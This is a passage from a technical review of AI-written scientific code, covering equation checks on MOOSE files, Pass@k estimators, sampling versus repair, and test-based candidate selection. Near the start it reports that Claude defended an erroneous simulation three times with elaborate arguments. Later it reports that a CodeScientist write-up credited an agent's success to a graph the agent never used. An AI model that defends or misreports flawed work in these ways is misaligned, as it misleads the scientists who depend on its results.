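*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a case study with the same platform, shows how such errors go unnoticed. A researcher new to MOOSE simulated the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, from methane gas. The researcher worked with GPT-5.4, later GPT-5.5, and with Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered only the flow pattern, and the error lasted through 13 more prompts.

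In another version, a formula for gas density was inverted, and graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost exact. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times with increasingly elaborate physical arguments.

This is one project, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it does show the value of setting a numerical criterion before each stage. For example, with the surface reaction switched off, the methane concentration should be the same everywhere. Testing for this exposes a wrong transport equation that would otherwise produce a plausible loss of methane. Like a small-batch run, the test uses a reduced version of the problem, but it also has an expected answer.

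### Reading the equation from the input file

Song and colleagues found the wrong files in MooseBench without solving any equations. MOOSE uses the finite element method, which multiplies the equation by a test function ψ and integrates over the object. For the rod with its ends held at zero, this gives

∫ ψ (∂u/∂t) dx + ∫ α (∂ψ/∂x)(∂u/∂x) dx = 0.

In a MOOSE input file, each integral corresponds to an object called a kernel. One kernel supplies the time derivative and another supplies the diffusion, with α as its coefficient. Other objects set the end temperatures and the starting temperatures. The equation can therefore be reconstructed from the file in four steps:

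1. A program looks up each kernel in a table that gives its mathematical term, and finds the coefficient.
2. It reads the boundary conditions, the starting values, the size of the object, and whether the problem changes with time.
3. It puts equivalent descriptions into one form. Two diffusion terms with coefficients 0.4 and 0.6, for example, become one with a coefficient of 1.
4. It compares each item with the expert's version and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item that it can't interpret counts as unresolved and never as satisfied.

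If a file for the rod gave the diffusivity as 0.5, the check would mark the coefficient as violated, because the specification requires 1.

Song and colleagues tested the check on files with deliberately introduced errors and on files with harmless changes. It accepted all 962 rewritten files that described the same physics, such as files with renamed variables. A simpler comparison of objects and values would have flagged 742 of them. Of 1,313 files with altered physics, the check flagged 1,286 as wrong and accepted none. The other 27 were unresolved or left no equation that the check could reconstruct.

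The check doesn't cover the grid, the convergence of the solver or the approximation error, so a file can pass and still give inaccurate numbers, and a convergence study is still necessary. The check can also flag a correct file that uses different units. It works because MOOSE files list the terms of the equation separately, which a rod solver written as ordinary Python loops doesn't do. Song and colleagues suggest that similar checks are possible for other platforms that list the terms separately, such as FEniCS and FiPy.

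### Repair needs the right specification

A repair loop that responds only to crashes will not detect a wrong coefficient if the program still runs. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recreates papers and checks for more than crashes. It first turns the paper into a list of requirements, such as a particular loss function or metric, and assigns each to a file. After writing the program, the system runs it and reviews every requirement. If the run or the review fails, the system requests a repair, naming the affected files and the requirements that already pass so that the fix doesn't undo them. It allows five rounds of repair for the whole program.

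ReproAgent scored 73.7 and AutoReproduce scored 49.6 on PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades code against a detailed list of what each of 20 papers requires. The scores come from different set-ups, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the requirement review alone.

Such feedback can mislead a model when the list of requirements is wrong. Song and colleagues gave models one chance to repair their MOOSE files, with either a report from the equation check or an instruction to check the file themselves. Since a user normally has no expert reference, the report compared the file with the model's own reading of the request. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, the report led to worse files than the self-check. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse, the model had misread the request, and following the report introduced new errors.

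These repairs would have scored higher on a test of whether the files ran. With GPT-5.4, 143 files ran after the report and 138 after the self-check, although the self-checked files matched the expert's version better on average. When Song and colleagues corrected the models' readings, the report became the better feedback for all three models. A scientist can therefore review the agent's list of equations, coefficients and boundary conditions before the repair loop starts.

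## Sampling several candidate programs and the chance that one runs

When repairs stop helping, an agent can discard the program and ask the model for a new one. It can also sample several candidates at the start and keep one that runs. The benefit depends on how often a single candidate runs and on whether the candidates tend to fail for the same reason.

### The chance that at least one candidate runs

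Let p be the chance that a single candidate runs to the end and returns a valid output. If candidates fail independently, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each candidate program has a probability p = 0.5 of running, independently of the others, the chance that at least one runs is 87.5% with three candidates and 99.9% with ten. If p = 0.05, ten candidates give only a 40% chance, and reaching 95% takes 59 candidates.

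The formula also works for correctness, with p as the chance that a candidate is correct. In practice, a correct candidate is harder to identify than one that runs, because running them all isn't enough without tests or a reference to compare against.

Candidates are independent if one candidate's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of running. This is a reasonable assumption for a fixed model and prompt, because each sample uses new random choices. But nobody knows the chance p that a candidate runs in advance, and a shared cause can push it close to zero. If the task needs a package that isn't installed, every candidate that imports it will crash, so a few failures are evidence that the rest will fail too. *AlignCoder* (2026) treats this as a correlation ρ between samples, which shrinks their effective number by a factor of 1 − ρ.

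### Why an average success rate misleads

Suppose that half of all candidates run, averaged over many tasks. If the chance p that a candidate runs is 0.5 for every task, ten candidates give a 99.9% chance that at least one runs. If instead p is 0.95 for half the tasks and 0.05 for the other half, at least one of the ten almost always runs on the easy tasks, but only 40% of the time on the hard ones. The overall chance is then about 70%.

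The extra candidates are mostly wasted on easy tasks, where the first one would have run anyway. This happens whenever p varies between tasks, so using the average p in the formula gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one candidate runs. The correlation rule comes fairly close here. Two candidates for the same task have a correlation of 0.81, so ten candidates count as 1.9 independent ones, which gives a 73% chance that at least one runs.

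Real results can be much closer to the uneven case. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, 52.9% of Gemma 4 31B's single replies were correct. The model solved eight of the 17 tasks in all five attempts, four in some attempts and five in none. If every task had p = 0.529, three attempts would include a correct program 90% of the time and would all be correct 15% of the time. The estimates from the actual counts are 62.9% and 47.1%.

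### Estimating Pass@k and Pass^k

If c of n tested candidates succeed, using c/n for p gives a biased estimate of the chance that at least one of k candidates succeeds. For example, when p is 0.5, n = 5 and k = 3, the estimate averages 80%, but the true value is 87.5%.

The standard estimator counts groups instead. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Of the C(n, k) possible groups of k candidates, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Therefore

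Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

For a benchmark, the tester calculates these for each task and then takes the average over tasks.

Hamdi and colleagues give the example of three successes in five trials, a success rate of 60% for one try. There are ten possible groups of three trials. Since only two trials failed, every group includes a success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

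These estimates are right on average but very coarse for a single task. With five trials, the estimate of Pass^3 can only be 0, 10, 40 or 100%. If the true success rate were 60%, the true Pass@3 would be 93.6% and the true Pass^3 would be 21.6%.

Published figures aren't always comparable, even when they have the same name. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026) calculates Pass^k as (c/n)ᵏ, which gives 21.6% in this example and is too high on average. The definition of success also varies. The same paper reports compile@k, which applies the Pass@k formula to whether a program compiles. Some simulation studies use the name Pass@k for the chance that at least one of k programs runs.

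The one-try rate suits someone who will ask once and use the answer. Pass@k suits someone who can draw several candidates and recognise a good one. When pass@k measures correctness, it is an upper limit on how often the user ends up with a correct program, because the user may choose an incorrect candidate even when a correct one is available. Pass^k suits someone who relies on the same system repeatedly, such as a laboratory that uses a model to write a new analysis script for every dataset.

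### Ten code changes for each idea

Some research systems routinely draw many candidates. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes ideas for improving language model training, writes the code and runs the experiments. For each idea, a model drafts ten code changes in parallel. Each change is a diff, a file that lists which lines of an existing program to remove and which to add. If a diff doesn't fit the program, the model receives the error log and may revise the diff up to twice. The system then runs the first version that applies cleanly.

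A clean patch is a much weaker test than a run. It shows that the diff matches the existing file, but the new lines can still call a function that doesn't exist. Let q be the chance that one diff applies, after any revisions, and r the chance that the patched program then runs. The chance of a completed experiment is roughly

[1 − (1 − q)¹⁰] · r.

With q = 0.5 the bracketed term is already 0.999, so the result is almost exactly r. Sampling ten candidates protects against unusable diffs, but the system runs only one of them and doesn't go back to the other nine if it crashes.

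Si and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each write code to test the same ideas, which came from Sonnet. On a task about training a small model to solve mathematics problems, 84% of the experiments finished with a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code and 42% when GPT-5 did. On a task about training a small language model faster, the figures were 90% and 78%. With 50 ideas per task, the second gap is only six ideas, and much of it could be due to chance.

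All the main results use ten diffs, so they don't show whether three would have worked as well. Running several patched versions on a small batch might help more. If every idea had r = 0.42, three tries would raise the completion rate to 80%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because most crashes came from complicated changes or packages the system didn't support, and those problems can affect every candidate for an idea.

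### Five attempts at each of 50 ideas

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) repeated the whole process of writing and debugging, making five separate attempts at each of 50 experiments on AI agents in text-based virtual worlds. Each attempt began with a short pilot version and could go through up to 25 rounds of debugging.

Of the 250 attempts, 41% finished. Another 32% reached the limit on debugging rounds, 18% ran out of time, and 9% failed because of problems such as code too long for the model to output.

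If every idea had the same 41% chance, five attempts would produce at least one finished experiment for 93% of ideas, or about 46 of the 50. We can't confirm this from the overall rate alone, because about 102 finished attempts could come from as few as 21 ideas or from all 50. Authors who make repeated attempts should therefore publish the number of successes for each task, which adds one column to a table.

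Jansen and colleagues used the repeated attempts to check whether the conclusions agreed, rather than to choose the best attempt. They called a result consistent if at least four of the five attempts reached the same conclusion, and limited if no more than two attempts finished. This approach resembles Pass^k more than Pass@k.

Running to completion was also a poor guide to correctness. The system flagged 19 ideas as having interesting results, but only six survived outside review, a reading of the code and attempts at replication. In one rejected experiment, the report credited an agent's success to a graph of verified facts, but the agent never used the graph it built and chose its actions at random.

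### Experiments that vary the number of candidates

Few studies have isolated how the number of candidate programs affects the chance that one runs. The closest experiment is in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, where Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) asked models to write small functions that each translate one component, such as a pump or a valve, into simulator code. A function passed if it ran on a dummy input, and each set-up had three runs.

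The table shows their results for Modelica, a language for describing physical systems with equations. In the "until it runs" rows, the coding agent OpenCode had to keep revising its code until a trial run succeeded. The last column shows what the formula gives for the one-try rate, as if every function were equally hard.

| Model and set-up | Ran, one try (%) | At least one of three ran (%) | Formula (%) |
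|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, direct | 46.2 | 69.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenCode | 25.6 | 30.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenCode until it runs | 84.6 | 92.3 | 99.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, direct | 87.2 | 92.3 | 99.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 69.2 | 84.6 | 97.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode until it runs | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Extra candidates helped in every row, but in all except the last they helped less than the formula predicts, as would be expected if some functions are much harder than others. The percentages are consistent with only 13 functions, so each function would move the third column by almost eight points. The researchers also corrected small errors such as missing brackets by hand, which somewhat inflates the one-try rates.

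Stürmer and colleagues compared the pressures and flows simulated by the Modelica code with a reference, and counted a component as correct if its average error was within 5% of the reference's range. No component met this standard in any set-up in the table, including the one in which every function ran in at least one of the three tries.

*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) provides less direct evidence because it reports how many programs were correct, not how many ran. Going from one candidate to three raised the success rate from 25% to 40% for GLM 4.7 Flash and from 85% to 88% for Claude Opus 4.7. If each candidate had succeeded independently with the same probability, three candidates would have given rates of 58% and almost 100%.

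Sampling more than a few candidates may add little. On 90 contest-style problems, *CollabCoder* (2026) found that raising the number of candidates from 5 to 25 increased the number of problems solved from 32 to 33. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. The method kept whichever candidate passed the most sample tests, so it may have discarded some correct ones.

Someone could isolate the effect without much difficulty by drawing 20 candidates per task, without repair, and recording whether each one ran and whether it was correct. The estimators above would then give curves for running and for correctness at every k up to 20.

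### Several candidates or one repaired program

Calls to the model can be used either to sample new candidates in parallel or to repair a failed program. The model writes each new candidate without information about earlier failures. A repair starts from the error message, but it also keeps the rest of the program, including any bad choice of method.

Repair has a better record than sampling at producing code that runs. In the Modelica results, repairing a single Qwen3-Coder-Next program produced a running one 84.6% of the time, while sampling three candidates without repair did so 69.2% of the time. Kimi K2.5 reached 92.3% with either approach. In *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write solvers for five kinds of differential equation. On average, 41% of the solvers ran at the first attempt and 84% ran after up to four rounds of debugging. Five fresh candidates could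 reach 93% if every model and equation had the same success rate, but the rates varied, and only 16.6% of first attempts ran for the compressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe gas flow. The study also tested multiple candidates, but it measured their accuracy, so those trials don't show whether sampling or repair is better at producing code that runs.

The finite element results favour sampling more often for correctness. The table compares the chance that at least one of three single replies is a correct program with the chance that SimpleAgent, which can run and revise its code, submits a correct one.

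| Model | Three single replies (%) | One SimpleAgent run (%) | Three SimpleAgent runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 | 75.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 | 57.6 | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 | 72.9 | 85.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 | 60.0 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 | 65.9 | 80.0 |

For five of the six models, three single replies were more likely to include a correct program than one agent run was to produce one. However, this comparison favors sampling, because the agent returns one program, while someone still has to work out which of the three replies is correct. Hamdi and colleagues also didn't give the two approaches equal computing budgets.

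With equal budgets, whether repairing a failed program works better than drawing a new sample seems to depend on the model. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair often did no better than fresh samples for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, especially on small budgets, though it worked better when the first samples were diverse. In more recent tests on short Python exercises, Arimbur found that repair matched or beat resampling for every model except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. A plausible reason is that stronger models make better use of error messages.

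The two approaches also combine well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes systems that draw several candidates and then debug each for a few rounds, though this makes the software more complicated. The last column of the table shows results for this kind of combination, and they are the highest for each of the six models. A few rounds per candidate are usually enough, since later repairs add little.

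### Making the candidates differ

Sampling several candidate programs helps only if they differ. The variety usually comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score z and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If at T = 1 the model would write the correct Δx² in the rod solver 90% of the time and the faulty 2Δx² 10% of the time, the faulty version's share would fall to about 1% at T = 0.5 and rise to 25% at T = 2.

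At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so its output is the same every time, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. At higher temperatures, candidates can differ by as little as a variable name or as much as the algorithm. Unlikely and often wrong choices also become more common, so p can fall as variety rises. A high temperature therefore makes more sense with many candidates than with one. Jansen and colleagues observed that agents' results vary even at a low temperature, because each round of debugging builds on the output of the previous one.

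Low variety among candidates is sometimes harmless. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) generated five programs from the same description for each of 16 statistical models, and for most models the five gave nearly identical results. Further candidates are unnecessary if those results are right, but drawing more in the same way is unlikely to reveal an error they all share.

Changing the prompt can remove a cause of failure that all the candidates share. Stürmer and colleagues varied the background material they gave the models and found that a short selection of the exact library functions needed worked better than anything else they tried, including the whole library. For the rod, one prompt could ask for the simple solver used so far and another for the backward Euler method, which remains stable at time steps long enough to make the simple solver unstable.

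A second model can solve tasks that the first never solves. In the finite element study, Claude Fable 5.1 failed in all five attempts to write the complete plate solver without helper functions, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times. On the Specht shape functions, Fable succeeded twice and Astra never. Based on the counts across all 17 tasks, the estimated chance that at least one of two candidates is correct is 91.8% for two from Fable, 90.6% for two from Astra, and 93.4% for one from each. The gain from mixing models is small with two candidates because both models solve most of the tasks. It should grow with more candidates, since extra ones from Fable alone would rarely if ever solve the plate task.

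Training can reduce the variety of a model's samples. Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas that scored well when run. At the start, 51 of 128 proposals for the language-model task were versions of two simple changes, and by the end, 119 were. The average score rose but the best score didn't. The model was proposing ideas rather than writing programs for a fixed specification, but the same could happen to a coding model rewarded only for its one-try success rate. Its Pass@1 would improve while its Pass@10 stayed the same.

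## Choosing among candidates with generated tests

If there is no trusted expected answer, the usual approach is to have the language model write tests too and keep the candidate that does best on them, although some of those tests will also be wrong.

### Selection by most tests passed

The simplest rule is to run every candidate on every generated test and keep the one that passes the most. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, work out when this rule is reliable. Let a be the chance that a generated test expects a wrong answer, so that a correct program fails it. Let b be the chance that a test expects the right answer and a wrong program fails it, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. On average, each test then puts a correct program at least b − a ahead of any wrong one. If b is larger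 than a, at least one of the N candidates is correct and the K tests are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) e^(−K(b − a)²/2).

With five candidates, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, this limit is 54% for 100 tests, 7% for 200 and 1% for 300. There is no such guarantee if b is smaller than a, because most of the tests that separate the two programs then expect the wrong one's output, and adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

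The quality of the tests matters more than their number. Xu and colleagues had a small model use its own tests to choose among 16 of its own programs on TACO, a set of programming problems. Selection barely helped, raising the share of problems solved from 5.6% in one try to 5.8%. They then trained the model to write better programs, and to write tests that a reference solution passes and wrong programs fail. After training, it solved 12.3% in one try and 20.5% with selection.

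### CodeT

Counting tests ignores how many candidates behave alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, introduced a method that uses both kinds of evidence, and much later work builds on it or compares itself with it. CodeT works as follows:

1. Sample many programs from the model, 100 per problem in the main experiments.
2. Ask the same model for tests, each an input with an expected output. The prompt contains the problem and an empty function, so the model doesn't see any candidate's code.
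3. Run every program on every test.
4. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Give each group a score equal to its number of programs times the number of tests they pass.
6. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently and at random. It also assumes that wrong programs are diverse, so two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance.

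Suppose the candidates are rod solvers that take the diffusivity α and a time, and return the midpoint temperature. The model has written six tests with a tolerance of 1%, but two of them expect 0.6105 where the correct temperature is 0.3727. The model could easily make this mistake, because books on probability often write the heat equation with an extra factor of ½.

| Test | Correct solver | Half the diffusivity | α left out |
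|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, time 0: expects 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| α = 0, time 0.1: expects 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| α = 1, time 0.1: expects 0.3727 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| α = 2, time 0.05: expects 0.3727 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| α = 1, time 0.1: expects 0.6105 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| α = 2, time 0.05: expects 0.6105 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Tests passed** | **4** | **4** | **3** |

Counting tests gives a tie between the correct solver and the one with half the diffusivity. With CodeT, the result depends on how many candidates of each kind the model happened to write:

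| Kind of program | CodeT succeeds | CodeT fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 programs × 4 tests = **8** | 2 programs × 4 tests = 8 |
| Half the diffusivity | 1 program × 4 tests = 4 | 3 programs × 4 tests = **12** |
| α left out | 1 program × 3 tests = 3 | None |

In the failing case, three programs and two tests share one misreading, so the second assumption is false.

Two exercises from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises, show that a wrong program can be chosen either by counting passed tests or by CodeT's score, which multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass. One exercise asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, and a group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Counting tests would have chosen a wrong program, but CodeT chose a correct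 one because it scored the groups 13,298 and 6,780. In the other exercise, the sorting order depends on the sum of the first and last values of a list. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. CodeT chose a wrong program because it scored the groups 552 and 474, although counting tests would have chosen a correct one.

With the strongest model Chen and colleagues tried, CodeT raised the share of exercises solved from 47.0% for a random candidate to 65.8%. But with a weaker model, 53 exercises had a correct program outside the top group. They attributed about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missing corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. These rates are out of date because models have improved greatly since 2022, but a stronger model can still misread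 a specification consistently.

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, give large groups less weight by multiplying the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs. The wrong group would still win in both the failing rod example, by 6.9 to 5.7, and the sorting exercise, by 276 to 274.

Their system also discards any test that the chosen program fails. Some filter is necessary, since as few as 35% of the generated tests were valid in one of their examples. But if the system has chosen the wrong program, the filter removes good tests. In the failing rod example, it would discard both tests that expect 0.3727.

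### Comparing outputs without expected answers

Language models can often generate an interesting test input more easily than its correct output. Some methods therefore drop the expected outputs and only check which candidates return the same results.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, describe a method called DiffCodeGen. It first runs one of the candidates with a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It then runs all the candidates on the inputs the fuzzer kept, and measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. It sorts the candidates into two clusters by distance and returns the most central program of the larger one. With 18 candidates, this raised the share of contest problems solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending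 on the model and set-up. DiffCodeGen beat a vote based on generated tests for six of seven models.

Random inputs can miss rare differences between programs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to search for them. The method first removes candidates that fail the examples in the problem statement. A symbolic execution tool then treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to look for a value that would make two programs behave differently. In one problem, it found that the list [0, 0, −1] made one candidate return 0 and another return 1, so the method put them in separate groups. If the tool finds no such input within a time limit, the method treats the programs as equivalent. Finally, it returns a program from the largest group.

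The table gives the average share of problems solved by seven models with ten candidates per problem. The last row is Pass@10.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| Symbolic equivalence | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Perfect choice | 87.3 | 70.4 |

Much of the symbolic method's advantage over CodeT probably comes from the examples in the problem statement. Without them, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench, to slightly below CodeT's. The number of problems where most programs in the largest group were wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. Cho and colleagues stress that agreement among programs doesn't guarantee correctness.

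Scientists can use the same filter. In the failing rod example, checking the programs against a single trusted value (0.3727 for α = 1 at time 0.1) would remove all three wrong programs before any vote.

Generated expected answers can also help identify correct programs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, grouping programs by their outputs alone solved 55.1% of the HumanEval exercises, while CodeT, which also uses the expected answers, solved 65.8%.

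### What disagreement shows

Even when a vote can't identify the correct program, the amount of disagreement puts a minimum on the model's error rate. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove this in a few lines. Let e be the probability that a randomly sampled program gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let d be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on the same input. If each input has only one correct output, two programs that differ can't both be right. Therefore

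d ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = 2e,

which means that e ≥ d/2.

With two correct rod solvers and three that halve the diffusivity, six of the ten possible pairs give different values at the midpoint at time 0.1. This gives d = 0.6, so the error rate is at least d/2, or 30%. The actual rate among the five is 60%.

There is no corresponding upper limit. If all five solvers halved the diffusivity, they would agree completely and all be wrong. Intermediate values of d are ambiguous too. When a share w of the programs make the same mistake and the rest are correct, d = 2w(1 − w). This is 0.32 for both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, so d alone can't show whether the minority or the majority is wrong.

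Valentin and colleagues measured how often disagreement reveals errors, using 16 models and ten programs per task. They tested two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. Among tasks where at least one program made an error, the programs disagreed in 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. In tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, although some of these apparent errors may be due to ambiguous exercises or faulty reference solutions.

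The method missed more errors with some of the stronger models. Disagreement among the sampled programs revealed 85% of the faulty HumanEval tasks for GPT-4 but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus, whose programs rarely differed. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share revealed from 54% to about 80% for GPT-4o on MBPP.

### Grouping floating-point outputs

Most of these experiments used exercises with exact answers, such as a whole number or a list. Scientific programs usually return floating-point numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

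DiffCodeGen converts outputs to text and compares them exactly, which can make it choose a wrong rod solver. Suppose three correct solvers use different grids or methods and return 0.3730, 0.3739 and 0.3753, while two faulty solvers use the same grid and both return 0.6122. Only the faulty solvers agree exactly. The lower bound on the error rate also fails, because two solvers can return different outputs and both be correct.

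A tolerance helps but makes the groups ambiguous. With a tolerance of 0.0015, 0.3730 matches 0.3739 and 0.3739 matches 0.3753, but 0.3730 doesn't match 0.3753. Cho and colleagues' method compares each new candidate with the first member of a group, so the groups can depend on the order of the candidates. Starting from 0.3739 gives one group of three, while starting from 0.3730 gives a group of two and a separate 0.3753.

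Sorting the outputs and looking for a gap is often better. The three correct values span 0.0023, and the distance to the faulty value is about a hundred times larger, so any tolerance between the two distances gives the same two groups. If there is no clear gap, refining the grid or naming the method in the specification should bring the outputs of correct solvers closer together.

Checking outputs against a tolerance can also expose a bad reference solution. In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested the reference solution to an exercise on finding a root of a polynomial, a point where its value is zero. It failed on 7 of 788 added inputs. At one supposed root, the polynomial's value was about −143, far outside the tolerance of 0.0001. If a vote had used this output as the correct answer, any candidate that found the real root would have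 been rejected.

### A Bayesian adversarial framework for scientific code

CodeT gives every test the same weight. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-for-Science Low-Code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework*, instead let the programs and the tests score each other over several rounds. One agent plans the work and writes tests, a second writes programs, and a third evaluates both. The process is:

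1. The planning agent breaks the scientist's request into smaller tasks and revises the plan until the scientist approves it.
2. It writes 15 initial tests, including checks on the structure and range of the data.
3. The coding agent receives the plan, the tests and some sample code, and writes 20 candidates.
4. The evaluator scores the candidates, the tests and the prompt.
5. The planning agent drops weak tests and adds new ones, keeping at least 20, and the system chooses which tests and sample programs go into the next prompt.
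6. The process stops when a candidate passes every test or, by default, after three rounds. In the second case, the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

Every test i starts with a weight Tᵢ of 1. A program's score is the share of the total weight that it earns by passing tests:

Cⱼ = (sum of Tᵢ over the tests that program j passes) / (sum of all Tᵢ).

A test gains weight if good programs pass it and bad ones fail it:

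new Tᵢ = 0.2 Tᵢ + 0.8 (average C of programs that pass − average C of programs that fail).

The prompt's score is the average test weight plus the average program score. The system uses these scores to update the probability of putting test i and sample program j together in the next prompt:

new p(i, j) ∝ p(i, j) · e^(E(i, j)),

where E(i, j) is the expected score of prompts that contain the pair. This is the Bayesian part, with the old probability as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. It is called adversarial because the planning agent looks for tests that the current programs find difficult but can still pass.

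Running every candidate can take a lot of computation, so after testing all the programs in the first round, the system estimates the scores of new ones from their similarity to those already tested. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. The system then selects five candidates for full evaluation, favouring those with a high estimate or a large uncertainty. However, similar code can behave very differently. A rod solver with Δt/(2Δx²) looks almost the same as one with Δt/Δx², so a high score for either could raise the estimate for the other.

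Mutual scoring can also amplify a shared error. Suppose five tests separate correct rod solvers from those that use half the correct diffusivity, but three of the tests have wrong expected values. The faulty solvers start with a score of 0.60 and the correct ones with 0.40. After one update, each wrong test has a weight of 0.36 and each right test 0.04. If the next candidates behave the same way, the faulty solvers score 0.93 and the correct ones 0.07. With three right tests and two wrong ones, the scores would favour the correct solvers just as strongly. Because the formulas strengthen whatever pattern the first tests contain, the scientist should check those tests along with the plan.

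Zeng and colleagues tested the framework with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis tasks from several sciences. The table shows the share of tasks for which the final program ran and the share it solved, with and without expert knowledge added to the prompt.

| Method | Ran, no added knowledge (%) | Solved, no added knowledge (%) | Ran, added knowledge (%) | Solved, added knowledge (%) |
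|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 52.9 | 11.8 | 41.2 | 10.8 |
| OpenHands | 78.4 | 19.6 | 73.5 | 27.5 |
| Self-debugging | 83.3 | 22.6 | 71.6 | 23.5 |
| Framework | 90.2 | 26.5 | 87.3 | 27.5 |

Without added knowledge, the framework raised the share of programs that ran from 52.9% to 90.2% and the share of tasks solved from 11.8% to 26.5%. More than half of the gain in solved tasks came from getting more programs to run. If the framework's running programs had solved tasks only as often as those from single replies, it would still have solved about 20% of tasks. In nearly two thirds of the tasks, its final program ran but didn't solve the task.

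The framework's advantage over simpler methods was modest. The percentages are consistent with 102 tasks, so it solved about four more than self-debugging when the prompt contained no added knowledge, and it tied with OpenHands when the prompt did. These results also don't isolate the effect of mutual scoring, because the framework includes planning, sample code, many candidates and repeated revision. Zeng and colleagues removed the adversarial tests in one experiment and found that including them improved results from the third round on, but that experiment used general programming exercises and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They acknowledge that the framework has difficulty enforcing physical laws that the request only implies.

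### Admitting a candidate and returning one

A simpler screen keeps every candidate that passes its own tests, then returns one of those candidates. In their October 2026 audit, Usami and colleagues examined these two steps separately. They used two sets of 32 short Python exercises and sampled four answers per exercise from each of two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b. Each answer was supposed to contain a program and at least three tests. A program passed the screen if its answer met this requirement and the program passed its own tests. The researchers then checked every program with a much larger, independent set of tests.

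| Exercises and model | Admitted, of 128 | Admitted but failed independent tests | Rejected but passed independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, Qwen | 80 | 4 | 43 |
| First set, gpt-oss | 100 | 7 | 20 |
| Second set, Qwen | 83 | 4 | 34 |
| Second set, gpt-oss | 107 | 9 | 14 |

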